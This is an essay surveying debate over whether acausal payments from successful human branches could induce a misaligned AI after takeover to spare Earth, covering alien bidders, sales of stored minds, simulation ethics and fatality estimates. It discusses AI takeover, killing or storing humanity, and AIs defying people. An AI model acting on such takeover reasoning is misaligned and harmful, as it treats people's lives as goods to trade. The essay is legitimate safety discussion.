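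The commenter artifex0 asked why a paperclip maximizer wouldn't copy the humans' scheme by simulating young AIs and rewarding the ones that rewrote themselves to want paperclips. Matolcsi answered that he and many others would give up a whole galaxy in the worlds they win to keep Earth in the worlds they lose. He expects few AIs elsewhere to feel this way about anything in our universe, because they have nothing here to protect. So it should be hard to outbid humanity for Earth in particular.

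This is a good reason to expect few rivals, but a single determined one would be enough. The AI sells to the highest bidder, so if one civilization badly wants Earth, it doesn't help humans that a trillion others have no interest in it.

AIs with linear returns can still make other kinds of trade. Matolcsi suggests that they might make objects that are both paperclips and corkscrews, if that were more efficient, and he doesn't think this would affect the deal about Earth. It could raise the price, though, by making the AI's territory more valuable to it. If trading lets the AI get one and a half planets' worth of paperclips from each planet, the galaxies it loses through a year's delay are worth one and a half times as much, and humans have to increase their payment by the same factor.

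A coalition of aliens that wanted whole galaxies would have the same effect on a larger scale. The AI could sell them galaxies and still leave Earth alone, but it would lose the sale of any galaxies that moved out of reach during a delay. If the coalition pays ten times what a galaxy is worth to the AI, a year's delay loses the AI 0.000000002 of a universe instead of 0.0000000002. A human offer of one part in 10 million still exceeds that loss if *w* is 0.25. If *w* is 1 percent, the offer is worth only 0.000000001, which is five times the AI's loss without the coalition but half its loss with it.

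The commenter artifex0 also suggested that the bargaining might end with an AI that has many possible simulators to please adopting the goal that satisfies as many of their goals as possible. Humans who ask for only one planet would be easy to include in such a compromise, unless somebody with more to offer objected.

### The crocodiles' descendants

Humans may also have to compete with other species from Earth. TsviBT worries that a coalition could have far more bargaining power than humanity because its history split from ours millions of years ago.

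Suppose that in the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago, the pseudosuchians (the group of reptiles that includes crocodiles) had a 20 percent chance of eventually producing an AI that shared their values. Their descendants would then control a fifth of all the worlds that have branched off since, and many different others would control the rest. Perhaps 5 percent of worlds would produce humans, and only 0.01 percent would produce humans who keep control of AI.

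With these figures, humans lose control in 4.99 percent of worlds, so *w* is about 0.002. If the successful humans pay one part in 10 million, the AI gains about 0.0000000002 of a universe, which barely covers a year's delay.

Suppose the crocodiles' descendants want Earth for a purpose that leaves no room for people, and that this would also delay the AI by a year. Their worlds have four times the measure of the ones where humans failed. If they offer one part in a billion, a hundredth of what the humans give, their bid is worth 0.000000004. That is twenty times the humans' bid, so they win. Humans would have to offer more than one part in 500,000 to beat them.

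The crocodiles' descendants have a smaller advantage if they want the same thing in every world they lost. They would have to spread their billionth over 80 percent of all worlds, which would reduce their bid to a quarter of a billionth. Humans could then win by paying slightly more than one part in 8 million. If the descendants only wanted the AI to be good to crocodiles, they would not be competing with humans, because the AI could leave both species alone.

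TsviBT expects AIs to notice which coalition is strongest. Before thinking hard about simulations, an AI might commit to finding out what that coalition wants and trading with it. TsviBT admits that an AI can predict human successors more easily because it has humans to study. But if it can work out what imaginary descendants of humans would trade for, doing the same for descendants of crows or whales shouldn't be much harder.

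Matolcsi doubts that those descendants would be interested. He doesn't expect many future humans to simulate worlds where crows build an industrial civilization and primates never get beyond baboons, just to reward the crows for treating the baboons well. He also wouldn't expect the crows' descendants to care much about their less intelligent relatives. No crow 50 million years ago worried about losing a war to the primates and wished for a way to protect its side if it lost, but humanity's successors could include people who lived through the arrival of superintelligence and remember fearing for their families.

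This makes a large bid from the crocodiles less likely. But in TsviBT's example, they control 2,000 times as many worlds as successful humans do. If they spent everything they set aside for this on the worlds where humans failed, they could match the human offer even if they cared about the result only 1/2,000 as much as the humans do.

### Selling the same mind twice

Some aliens might want people rather than the planet. Greenblatt considers aliens who would spend a huge fraction of their resources on performing rituals on the original civilization, and doubts that they would win the bidding. He adds that if the AI has scanned people's brains, it can sell copies of the scans to every bidder, since copying them takes almost no resources. Saving people in the first place takes most of the resources. Running their minds decently afterward should take far less than 10<sup>−25</sup> of the universe,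 which by Ord's count is about a thousandth of a star.

Bids for copies therefore add up instead of competing. Suppose the AI would lose a trillionth of its resources by scanning everyone. Three kind buyers each make an offer worth 0.2 trillionths to it, and two buyers with strange plans each make one worth 0.3 trillionths. The offers total 1.2 trillionths, so the AI scans everyone and sells each buyer a copy. The kind buyers' offers total only 0.6 trillionths, so without the other two buyers the AI wouldn't have saved anyone.

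Buyers of minds don't necessarily threaten people living on Earth, either. If the AI can scan a brain without harming it, it can leave people alone and sell copies of them. Sparing people conflicts with selling copies if scanning is fatal, if a buyer insists on having the only copy, or if the humans paying for the rescue forbid sales. In the last case, those humans would have to compensate the AI for the sales it gave up.

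But if several buyers can each have a copy of a person, a cruel buyer can have one too. In response to Soares's 2022 essay, Wei Dai worried that charitable aliens might not be the only ones trying to influence what happens to human bodies and minds, and that some of the others might have a frightening morality. Even if one copy of a person lives happily with kind aliens, another buyer could own a second copy and run it a million times. Greenblatt acknowledges that people may not want aliens to use their uploads in bizarre rituals.

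The kind buyers could insist that the AI sell to nobody else. They would then have to cover the whole loss from scanning, which in the example means raising their total offer from 0.6 trillionths to more than 1 trillionth. If the strange buyers were willing to pay 5 trillionths between them, the kind buyers would have to beat that as well. They could also expect some parties to fake an interest in cruelty, hoping to be paid to stop. Ignoring such threats would discourage the fakers but wouldn't stop buyers who really wanted cruelty.

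Civilizations might instead settle on common rules about what nobody may buy. To do so, they would have to understand one another without making contact. If each tried to simulate the other, its simulation would have to include the other's simulation of it, and so on forever. Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* describes an alternative in which each party writes an argument or formal proof about the other, constructed so that it confirms itself without this regress. This also takes much less computing power than simulation.

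If Critch is right about this, a rule against buying minds to hurt them becomes easier to agree on, but entering the bidding also becomes easier for everyone, including civilizations that reject the rule.

A cruel buyer might also fear that it is being tested in a simulation. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes that strong agents have a reason to protect weaker ones, because even stronger agents may be testing how they behave. The simulators would create worlds in which even mathematics and logic seem different, so that nothing in the simulation would reveal what the outside world is like. An alien civilization that had bought a human mind could then never be certain that its own world was real. This proposal has the same weakness as Matolcsi's original scheme, because the aliens would also have to believe that their testers would reward kindness rather than something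 else.

Wei Dai also made a more hopeful point. If some aliens care whether a person's body survives, they have a reason to pay misaligned AIs to keep people physically alive, rather than recovering their minds later.

### Sale to local aliens

Soares thinks Matolcsi's whole scheme amounts to a simpler transaction, which he calls "sale to local aliens". He kept this view even after conceding the argument about whether simulators could choose realistic enough AIs.

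Soares starts from the version in which successful humans secretly watch a real planet. If a misaligned AI there gives its makers a star, the humans come out of hiding and pay it two. He points out that the humans needn't hide. They could go to any misaligned AI they met in space, ask whether it had kept a copy of its makers, and buy the copy for one star. They could revive the makers, give them a star, and "teach them about friendship". In both versions, the AI ends up one star richer, its makers have a star, and the humans are two stars poorer.

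If an AI can predict that some aliens will pay for its makers, it has a reason to keep copies of its makers until it meets such aliens. This doesn't require fooling the AI about where it is.

In the meantime, Matolcsi's AI has to let its makers go on living, whereas the AI in Soares's version can kill everyone as long as it stores their minds. If the nearest aliens are 100 million light-years away, the wait for an offer will be at least 50 million years.

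One star would also be far too little. If the delay from scanning everyone loses the AI a trillionth of its resources, it loses about 10 billion stars, and one star would make up for only 16 microseconds of that delay. Together, the buyers would have to pay about a fiftieth of an average galaxy, or two galaxies if the AI thought it had only a 1 percent chance of ever meeting a buyer. A civilization that owned billions of galaxies could afford this, but it would have to want the people very much.

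Soares thinks that describing the scheme as a sale makes it easier to see who might buy humans and why. Some aliens would buy humans to give them the kind of future they would have wished for, and he hopes that humanity would do this for others, out of kindness as well as reciprocity. But many other aliens would probably buy humans for alien reasons, and might reshape them to fit their own ideas of what creatures should be. Because few bidders would be friendly to humans, he expects the result to be strange rather than good, and his main advice to anyone wondering what they will experience after a takeover is to expect nothing. If an AI stores everyone's mind and sells the copies to whoever wants them, he thinks it is fair to say the AI has killed everybody.

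He is less gloomy about the distant buyers. If they outbid the local ones, his best guess is that they will be a coalition of kind aliens, perhaps including some surviving humans. Even then, whatever they spend on humanity can't be spent on good things elsewhere.

Matolcsi accepts that successful humans could buy the freedom of doomed aliens. He would also run invented simulations, but says the disagreement may not be very important.

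Greenblatt also disagrees with Soares about what payments could achieve. He thinks they could change, in the ordinary sense, how AIs behave in the real world, so that people who would have died go on living in their own bodies. He thinks it is quite feasible to buy humans eventual control of the whole solar system. Most of the price would be for avoiding the early slaughter and delay.

Neither of them can estimate how much strange buyers would pay. But the auction suggests that humans are more likely to be left alone on Earth than to be safe as stored minds. Everyone who wants people left alone can contribute to the same purchase, while buyers who want Earth for different purposes often have to bid against one another. Strange buyers don't have this disadvantage with stored minds, because each can have a copy.

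### Other uses for the payers' money

Even if nobody else wants Earth, the humans or aliens who might save it have other uses for their resources. Soares argues, about insurance pools, that a competent civilization would probably find emergencies closer to home, and the same argument applies here.

Suppose, for example, that successful humans set aside one part in 10 million for rescues and divide it equally among ten causes, one of which is paying misaligned AIs. That tenth would cover a year's delay twelve times over if *w* is 0.25, but only half a year if *w* is 0.01.

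One of the ten causes might be rescue simulations, which Soares suggested as an alternative to paying the AI. Habryka also leans towards simulating humanity, or recreating Earth as a reserve, and isn't sure he would want to spend his bargaining power on preventing extinction in other universes. TsviBT asks how Matolcsi's scheme is better than simulating many possible worlds and bringing out people who are about to die from any cause. Payers satisfied with this wouldn't need the AI to spare anyone. TsviBT notes that they would only need to persuade it to kill people instantly and painlessly.

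If *w* is 1 percent, there are about a hundred failed worlds for each successful one, and paying for a year's delay takes one part in 50 million of what the successful humans own. By Greenblatt's figure, they could instead run the minds from all of those failed worlds with less than 10<sup>−23</sup> of their resources, which is at least two quadrillion times less.

They might waste much of that saving on people who never existed, since they can't tell exactly who died. But they could make about two quadrillion guesses for each real population, so their guesses could have about 50 bits more entropy than the real histories. Soares considered roughly this level of accuracy a very generous assumption. If their guesses were 1,000 bits off, they would almost never recreate the right people, and of the two plans, only paying the AI would have a serious chance of helping those people.

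Faville cares somewhat about using humanity's bargaining power to increase the share of minds like ours that end up in very good situations. He thinks it is more important to have fewer of them in terrible situations, and more important still to pursue less parochial goals. A civilization that agreed with him might pay to keep stored minds away from cruel buyers before it paid to spare anyone's planet.

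On the other hand, Faville doesn't think alien civilizations would have to give up much else to insure humanity. If humanity's successor offers them good enough terms, they can expect to make a profit, which they can use for whatever else they want. They might still decline if another opportunity required everything they had at once, or became less valuable the longer they waited. This argument applies only to civilizations that expect something in return. Aliens who rescue humans out of kindness make no profit, so every planet they give to an AI is one they can't use to help somebody else.

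## Whether the winners would pay, and what the promise changes now

By the time humans could pay a misaligned AI in another branch, they would already be safe. David Matolcsi expects this to weaken his resolve to pay. He now fears that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a small part of the universe to prevent that seems an obviously good deal. But if things go well, then a million years later, with all his friends alive, he might see no reason to give up good planets for a strange trade. He therefore wanted to promise in advance that he would pay.

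### A child's vow

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai doubts that anyone can make such a promise, because nothing people do today would bind them after superintelligence arrives. Matolcsi described his commitment as his current self yelling at his future self. Dai compares this to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Since nobody knows whether the humans who succeed will pay, Dai thinks the proposal is much weaker.

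Matolcsi agreed that he couldn't bind himself, but thought the comparison supported him. If the child had solemnly promised to spend only one part in 100 million of the fortune on action figures, which is $10 for a billionaire, Matolcsi would expect the adult to keep the promise.

Dai replied that small sums seem trivial to rich people partly because they run out of good ways to use money. Utilitarians in the far future would spend resources directly on what they ultimately value, such as happy lives, so they could always use more. Giving up one part in 100 million would be a much bigger sacrifice for them. They might still pay if they thought they owed something to their former selves, but Dai doubts they would think so.

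Buck Shlegeris advises people to commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after superintelligence arrives, and to paying if it still seems like a good idea. He finds acausal trade potentially very scary and doesn't want anyone to make stronger commitments than necessary. For example, if someone had vowed to give almost anything to save people in other worlds, an AI might threaten those people to get more.

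Matolcsi worried that his future self, thinking carefully and with nothing personally at stake, would decide he was a total utilitarian after all. He suggested promising to pay as long as no serious new drawbacks appeared and the costs and benefits still looked about the same as in 2024. In a later comment, he agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should promise specific actions before people understand how to deal with blackmail. He still intends to keep a looser promise that, if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening things were before.

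The AI doesn't need a guarantee that humans will pay. The commenter avturchin suggested that an AI with no idea whether they would should put the chance at 50 percent, and would still want the deal. That estimate is based only on ignorance, but a much lower one could be enough. If humans offer one part in 10 million of their resources and *w* is 25 percent, the offer makes up for a year's delay if the AI puts the chance that they will pay above 0.8 percent. If *w* is 1 percent, the AI has to put the chance above 20 percent.

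An AI that cares about all branches can also treat these percentages as the share of successful worlds that pay. It doesn't matter to such an AI whether any particular person keeps a promise.

### Reasons to pay without a promise

Winners who follow updateless decision theory (UDT) would pay even if they had never promised to, because paying was the best policy before anyone knew who would win. Anthony DiGiovanni asked why Dai's future self would stick to UDT once it was no longer beneficial. Dai answered that if a future self follows something like UDT, it will be because it seems right by that self's best understanding of philosophy, not because of an earlier commitment. Dai no longer fully endorses UDT, so counting on everyone else to still accept it millions of years from now would be risky.

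People could make payment more reliable by building UDT into their AIs. If UDT always recommends continuing to follow UDT, those AIs would never abandon it, whatever people later concluded. Dai objects even more strongly to building it in.

It is also unclear how much of their knowledge the winners should set aside. Paul Christiano is sure he should judge decisions from roughly what he knew in 2012, when he had started to think about these arguments. He isn't sure whether to go back further, perhaps to a point where he knew little about his own values or even basic arithmetic. The simplest version of the deal only requires the winners to decide as they would have before they knew whether humanity would keep control of AI.

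UDT deals with changes in what people know, but Matolcsi also worries that what he wants may change. If he wins and learns only that his friends are safe, under UDT he should still pay. But if he has also become a total utilitarian, paying was never the best policy by his new values.

### Who gains from the trade

For a total utilitarian who values every planet equally, the deal is very bad. If there are 10<sup>22</sup> reachable planets, Ord's figures imply that an AI loses about 2 trillion of them by accepting a year's delay. Humans have to compensate the AI for that loss, so, weighted by measure, they give up at least 2 trillion planets for each Earth they save.

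Soares thinks large universes are worth even more than this suggests. In a comment under his 2022 essay, he guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones, since two people can have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms. He wouldn't exchange half of one universe for half of another, even if trade between branches were free.

Vanessa Kosoy called this astronomically wrong. Kosoy argued that two people in one room may be better off than two people alone, but two rooms with a trillion people each are practically as good as one room with 2 trillion. Nobody can get to know more than a few hundred people well, and Kosoy thinks the benefit of meeting more falls off exponentially. A tiny fraction of a universe would almost satisfy Kosoy's own preferences. Leaving aside trades with other minds, Kosoy would gladly choose a guaranteed utopia of 100 million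 people, including friends and family, over a 99 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of any outcome, however good.

Another commenter accused Kosoy of confusing whether you would enjoy meeting people with whether it is good that they exist. The commenter argued that if someone on another planet were being tortured for thousands of years, you would want it to stop even if you could never meet or help them. Kosoy answered that a person can care about everyone equally and still value each additional person less than the last. Kosoy also thinks people can give attention to only a limited number of others, so a button that saves a million people is worth almost as much to them as one that saves a billion.

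Kosoy's argument about company answers Soares's example of the two rooms, but it doesn't give a total utilitarian a reason to pay. A utilitarian can agree that the trillionth neighbour adds nothing to anyone's social life and still count that neighbour's happiness in full.

Many people have some sympathy for both views. Matolcsi has become more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, but he pictures his moral beliefs as a parliament in which each theory holds some seats. The simple wish that his friends not die still holds far more than one seat in 100 million. If he divided his resources in proportion to the seats, the share for that wish would easily cover the deal.

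### Eighty people

Matolcsi makes the same argument about humanity as a whole. If the 8 billion people alive today each got an equal share of the universe, 80 of them could together give one part in 100 million. That is his estimate of the most an AI would lose from a year's delay. He doesn't expect exactly this division, and acknowledges that more people would have to contribute if success were less likely than failure.

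The table shows how many people would have to give up their whole share to make up for a year's delay, using both Ord's figure and Matolcsi's higher estimate.

| Ratio *w* of successful to failed worlds | If the AI loses one part in 5 billion | If the AI loses one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 people | 80 people |
| 0.25 | 7 | 320 |
| 1% | 160 | 8,000 |
| One in a million | 1.6 million | 80 million |

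If each person gave only 1 percent of their share, a hundred times as many would have to take part. By Ord's figure, that would be 16,000 people at a ratio of 1 percent, or 160 million at a ratio of one in a million. Finding 16,000 seems achievable if even a few in every million people feel as Matolcsi does.

The calculation assumes that individuals will own resources and can use them as they like. Soares's comments suggest a future in which everyone's considered values converge, and if they converged on total utilitarianism, nobody would want to pay. Matolcsi replies that a future doesn't sound very glorious if it lacks even a tiny dissenting faction, or if it stops such a faction from acting on its values. His reply is a reason to hope the winners will stay divided, but it doesn't show that they will.

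### Recreating people instead

Some of the winners might care about people in failed worlds but prefer to help them with rescue simulations. Habryka told Matolcsi that he didn't plan to spend his part of the universe on paying AIs, though Matolcsi was free to. He thinks anyone who wants more experiences of living on an Earth that survives should simulate such Earths directly. TsviBT adds that the winners could save computing power by tossing quantum coins to decide whom to simulate, so that different branches would recreate different people.

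Simulating people takes far fewer resources than paying an AI for a year's delay, as the auction arithmetic showed, though the people the winners simulate may never have existed. Simulation is probably the better plan for someone who thinks a person survives as long as a close enough copy goes on living.

But Habryka doesn't think rescue simulations should reassure anybody. He says he could use them to win any argument. If someone insisted that AI would advance suddenly, he could promise to run so many simulations of early Earth in which AI advanced slowly that nearly everyone would experience slow progress. He accepts that not wanting to die is more reasonable than wanting to be right about the speed of AI, but thinks both arguments twist the ordinary meaning of "what will happen".

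Greenblatt suspects that most people care about what happens in base reality, the world outside any simulation. People who want their friends to keep living there in their own bodies have a reason to pay the AI, even though copies of them would take fewer resources.

### The people inside the simulations

Matolcsi's plan involves simulations too, and the AIs being tested may do terrible things in them. If each successful world simulated a million Earths with 8 billion people on each, it would simulate 8 quadrillion people. If takeovers killed a quarter of them, as Greenblatt guesses for real takeovers, the winners in each world would have arranged 2 quadrillion violent deaths. With *w* at 0.25, the winners would run 250,000 simulated Earths for each real one they hoped to save.

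If the simulated people have experiences, Matolcsi's rule that they must all end up glad to exist could be hard to follow. In a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he admits that not everyone believes a good afterlife can make up for every harm, so it may be hard to make them all grateful without interfering with their free will.

Matolcsi would rather the simulated people had no experiences, but it may be hard to tell whether they do. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that is physically just like a person but feels nothing. Matolcsi argued that because he knows he is conscious, he has some evidence that he isn't in one of his own simulations. The commenter Stephen Fowler objected that if zombies were possible, a zombie would have the same brain and so the same belief that it was conscious. James Faville agreed. Another commenter, green_leaf,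 replied that zombies don't have beliefs in the conscious sense, so anyone who does can tell that they aren't a zombie.

Even if green_leaf is right, this doesn't help someone looking at the simulation from outside. The simulated people would talk about their feelings either way, because otherwise the AI would notice that something was wrong.

These problems give the winners a strong reason to predict what an AI would do without creating anyone, if they can. Greenblatt doesn't think common-sense morality would approve of running simulations for this purpose, but he finds it perfectly normal to rescue aliens who would have rescued us.

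### What it changes today

Habryka agrees that arguments of this kind work to some extent, but has never made them a priority. He describes trade between branches as a "potential multiplier on our success". People who control some of the future can trade part of it for something in another branch, but this doesn't make success less desirable than failure. He thinks people should still get as much control over the long-term future as they can, and can work out the terms of any trade later.

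To see when this is right, suppose that a world where humans succeed is worth 1, a world where the AI leaves them on Earth is worth *s*, and a world where everyone dies is worth nothing. If humans succeed in a fraction *P* of worlds, the average value without a deal is *P*. If the deal saves people in all the failed worlds, it is

*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*

Raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.01 without the deal and 0.01 × (1 − *s*) with it. This is still an improvement if *s* is less than 1, so Habryka is right that people should keep trying to succeed. But someone who thinks life on a spared Earth is half as good as success gains only half as much from each extra point, which could affect how they divide their efforts between AI and other causes. For a total utilitarian, *s* is practically zero, so nothing changes.

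The extra points could also be worth much more if they raised the success rate above about one branch in 500. Below that rate, the deal fails because Matolcsi's one part in 10 million is too little to compensate for a year's delay.

Matolcsi agrees that working out the details isn't a top priority. He also warns against complacency, since losing everything but Earth would still be a huge tragedy to anyone who wants to fill the universe with good things.

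TsviBT thinks that if humans can already make agreements with whoever might be simulating them, they should stop being cruel to crows now, in case the simulators are descended from crows. Shlegeris would put off such questions until humans are ready to build simulations themselves. Matolcsi sees a small extra reason to treat animals well, but thinks it is weaker than the AI's reason to spare humans, because he would be surprised if anybody had simulated our world to test how people treat crows.

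He does think humans should reward the AIs that work for them, and says in a footnote that if humanity succeeds, it should pay them in planets or even percentages of the universe. In Redwood Research's proposal, developers reward an AI after each task, but an AI waiting for planets would have to trust people to pay once they no longer needed its help.

### How many people a takeover would kill

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. His estimate combines three causes of death. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

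| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry expands and makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance, including extinction, that a large share of people die |
| The AIs actively want to kill people or do something as bad to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The AIs kill people to take or keep power | 5%, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average |

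Payment matters most for the first cause. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care slightly or because somebody compensates them. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive won't be enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or can't agree to slow down together. That leaves a roughly 70 percent chance (85 percent times 80 percent) that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises the odds of survival somewhat, because some AIs might care a lot about humans or have no wish to expand quickly.

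In the comments under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives a 75 percent chance that trade would get AIs to spend more than one part in 10 billion of their resources on keeping humans alive, assuming that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for something else. He also gives a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough to spend that much without trade. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84 percent, close to his original figure.

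His optimism therefore depends heavily on trade. If kindness were the AIs' only motive, the 70 percent would fall to about 28 percent. In 2024 Greenblatt thought kindness was more likely than trade to save humanity, but by 2025 he credited trade with about 60 percent of the chance that AIs would have a small motive to spare us, though without much confidence.

Some readers found these numbers far too high. One gave AIs only a 10 to 15 percent chance of having even a small reason to keep people alive. That reader attributed 1 percentage point of this to trade with successful human branches, which they expected to be too rare to offer much, and most of the rest to aliens.

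In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die if AI takes over. Levin gives a 29 percent chance that a superintelligence causes extinction or keeps only a tiny remnant of humanity in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. The 89 percent figure follows if AI takes over only in the first two cases and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 0.89.

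Levin thinks few situations would lead an AI to kill half of humanity and stop there. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down, but once they fail, deaths can rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that do kill people, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers.

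This is a problem for a deal that offers the AI just enough to accept a short delay. If a violent takeover was more likely to succeed, the AI would need a strong motive to choose a gentler one, and the earlier figures showed that a tiny payment can't provide it. The deal could still work if the AI was already so powerful that resistance hardly mattered, or if it moved people into shelters before they had reason to fight.

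Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh how many galaxies it stood to lose. When today's AIs defy people, Levin says, they have usually lapsed into something like hallucination, psychosis or a deliberately malicious role. A superintelligence might run a physics experiment whose results upset its understanding of the world, and then kill everyone even at great risk to itself, and no offer would influence it in that state.

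Greenblatt and Levin agree that their disagreement shouldn't change what most people do. Both expect a takeover to kill billions on average.

### Whether to say that everyone dies

Matolcsi nevertheless considers the argument a strong case against claiming a more than 80 percent chance that AI will kill literally everyone. He wants people who claim this to stop or explain where he is wrong. He is particularly annoyed with people who warn parents that AI will kill their children but wouldn't give up a billionth of the universe to prevent it. He respects utilitarians who care only about the long-term future, but thinks they should say so openly.

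Greenblatt agrees that people should be more careful. He objects to posts by Soares and Yudkowsky that refute weak arguments for survival without mentioning stronger ones. Habryka defends Soares's 2022 essay as making a narrower point, that decision theory gives no extra hope to someone who already expects nearly all branches to fail. Matolcsi replies that most readers, if polled, would say they took the essay to mean that no such argument could save them or their families. Carl Shulman suggests polling language models in place of readers.

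Habryka thinks "literally everyone you know dies" gives a truer picture than telling people that an AI might leave them alone. He argues that even if humans in other worlds paid for these people's survival, the AI would have taken everything else, and the humans who paid would have given up something just as valuable. Greenblatt prefers to say that a takeover has a high probability of killing billions. Habryka replied that this was far too weak, because a few billion deaths would set the world's population back by only a few decades, whereas a takeover would destroy humanity's whole future. Greenblatt added that a takeover would also end humanity's control over that future.

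Soares is often willing to mention that an AI might sell people's stored minds to aliens, but doesn't think he has to every time. He compares leaving it out to telling someone to wear a seatbelt without adding that they might turn out to be immortal. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the same possibility and thinks it covers most of the relevant hopes and fears.

In 2025 the two men published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, emphasizes that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a small amount. Both points count against an AI keeping people because it likes them or finds them useful. They don't rule out the deal, because a paperclip maximizer could spare people it had no use for if somebody paid it in paperclips.

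Another page of the supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, is relevant to Matolcsi's complaint about the children. Soares and Yudkowsky write that they care both about whether people alive today die and about what happens in the long-term future. They see no real conflict between the two, because they think holding off on superintelligence for the foreseeable future is best for both. But humans who had already built superintelligence safely would still face a conflict, since they couldn't use any galaxy they gave to an AI elsewhere.
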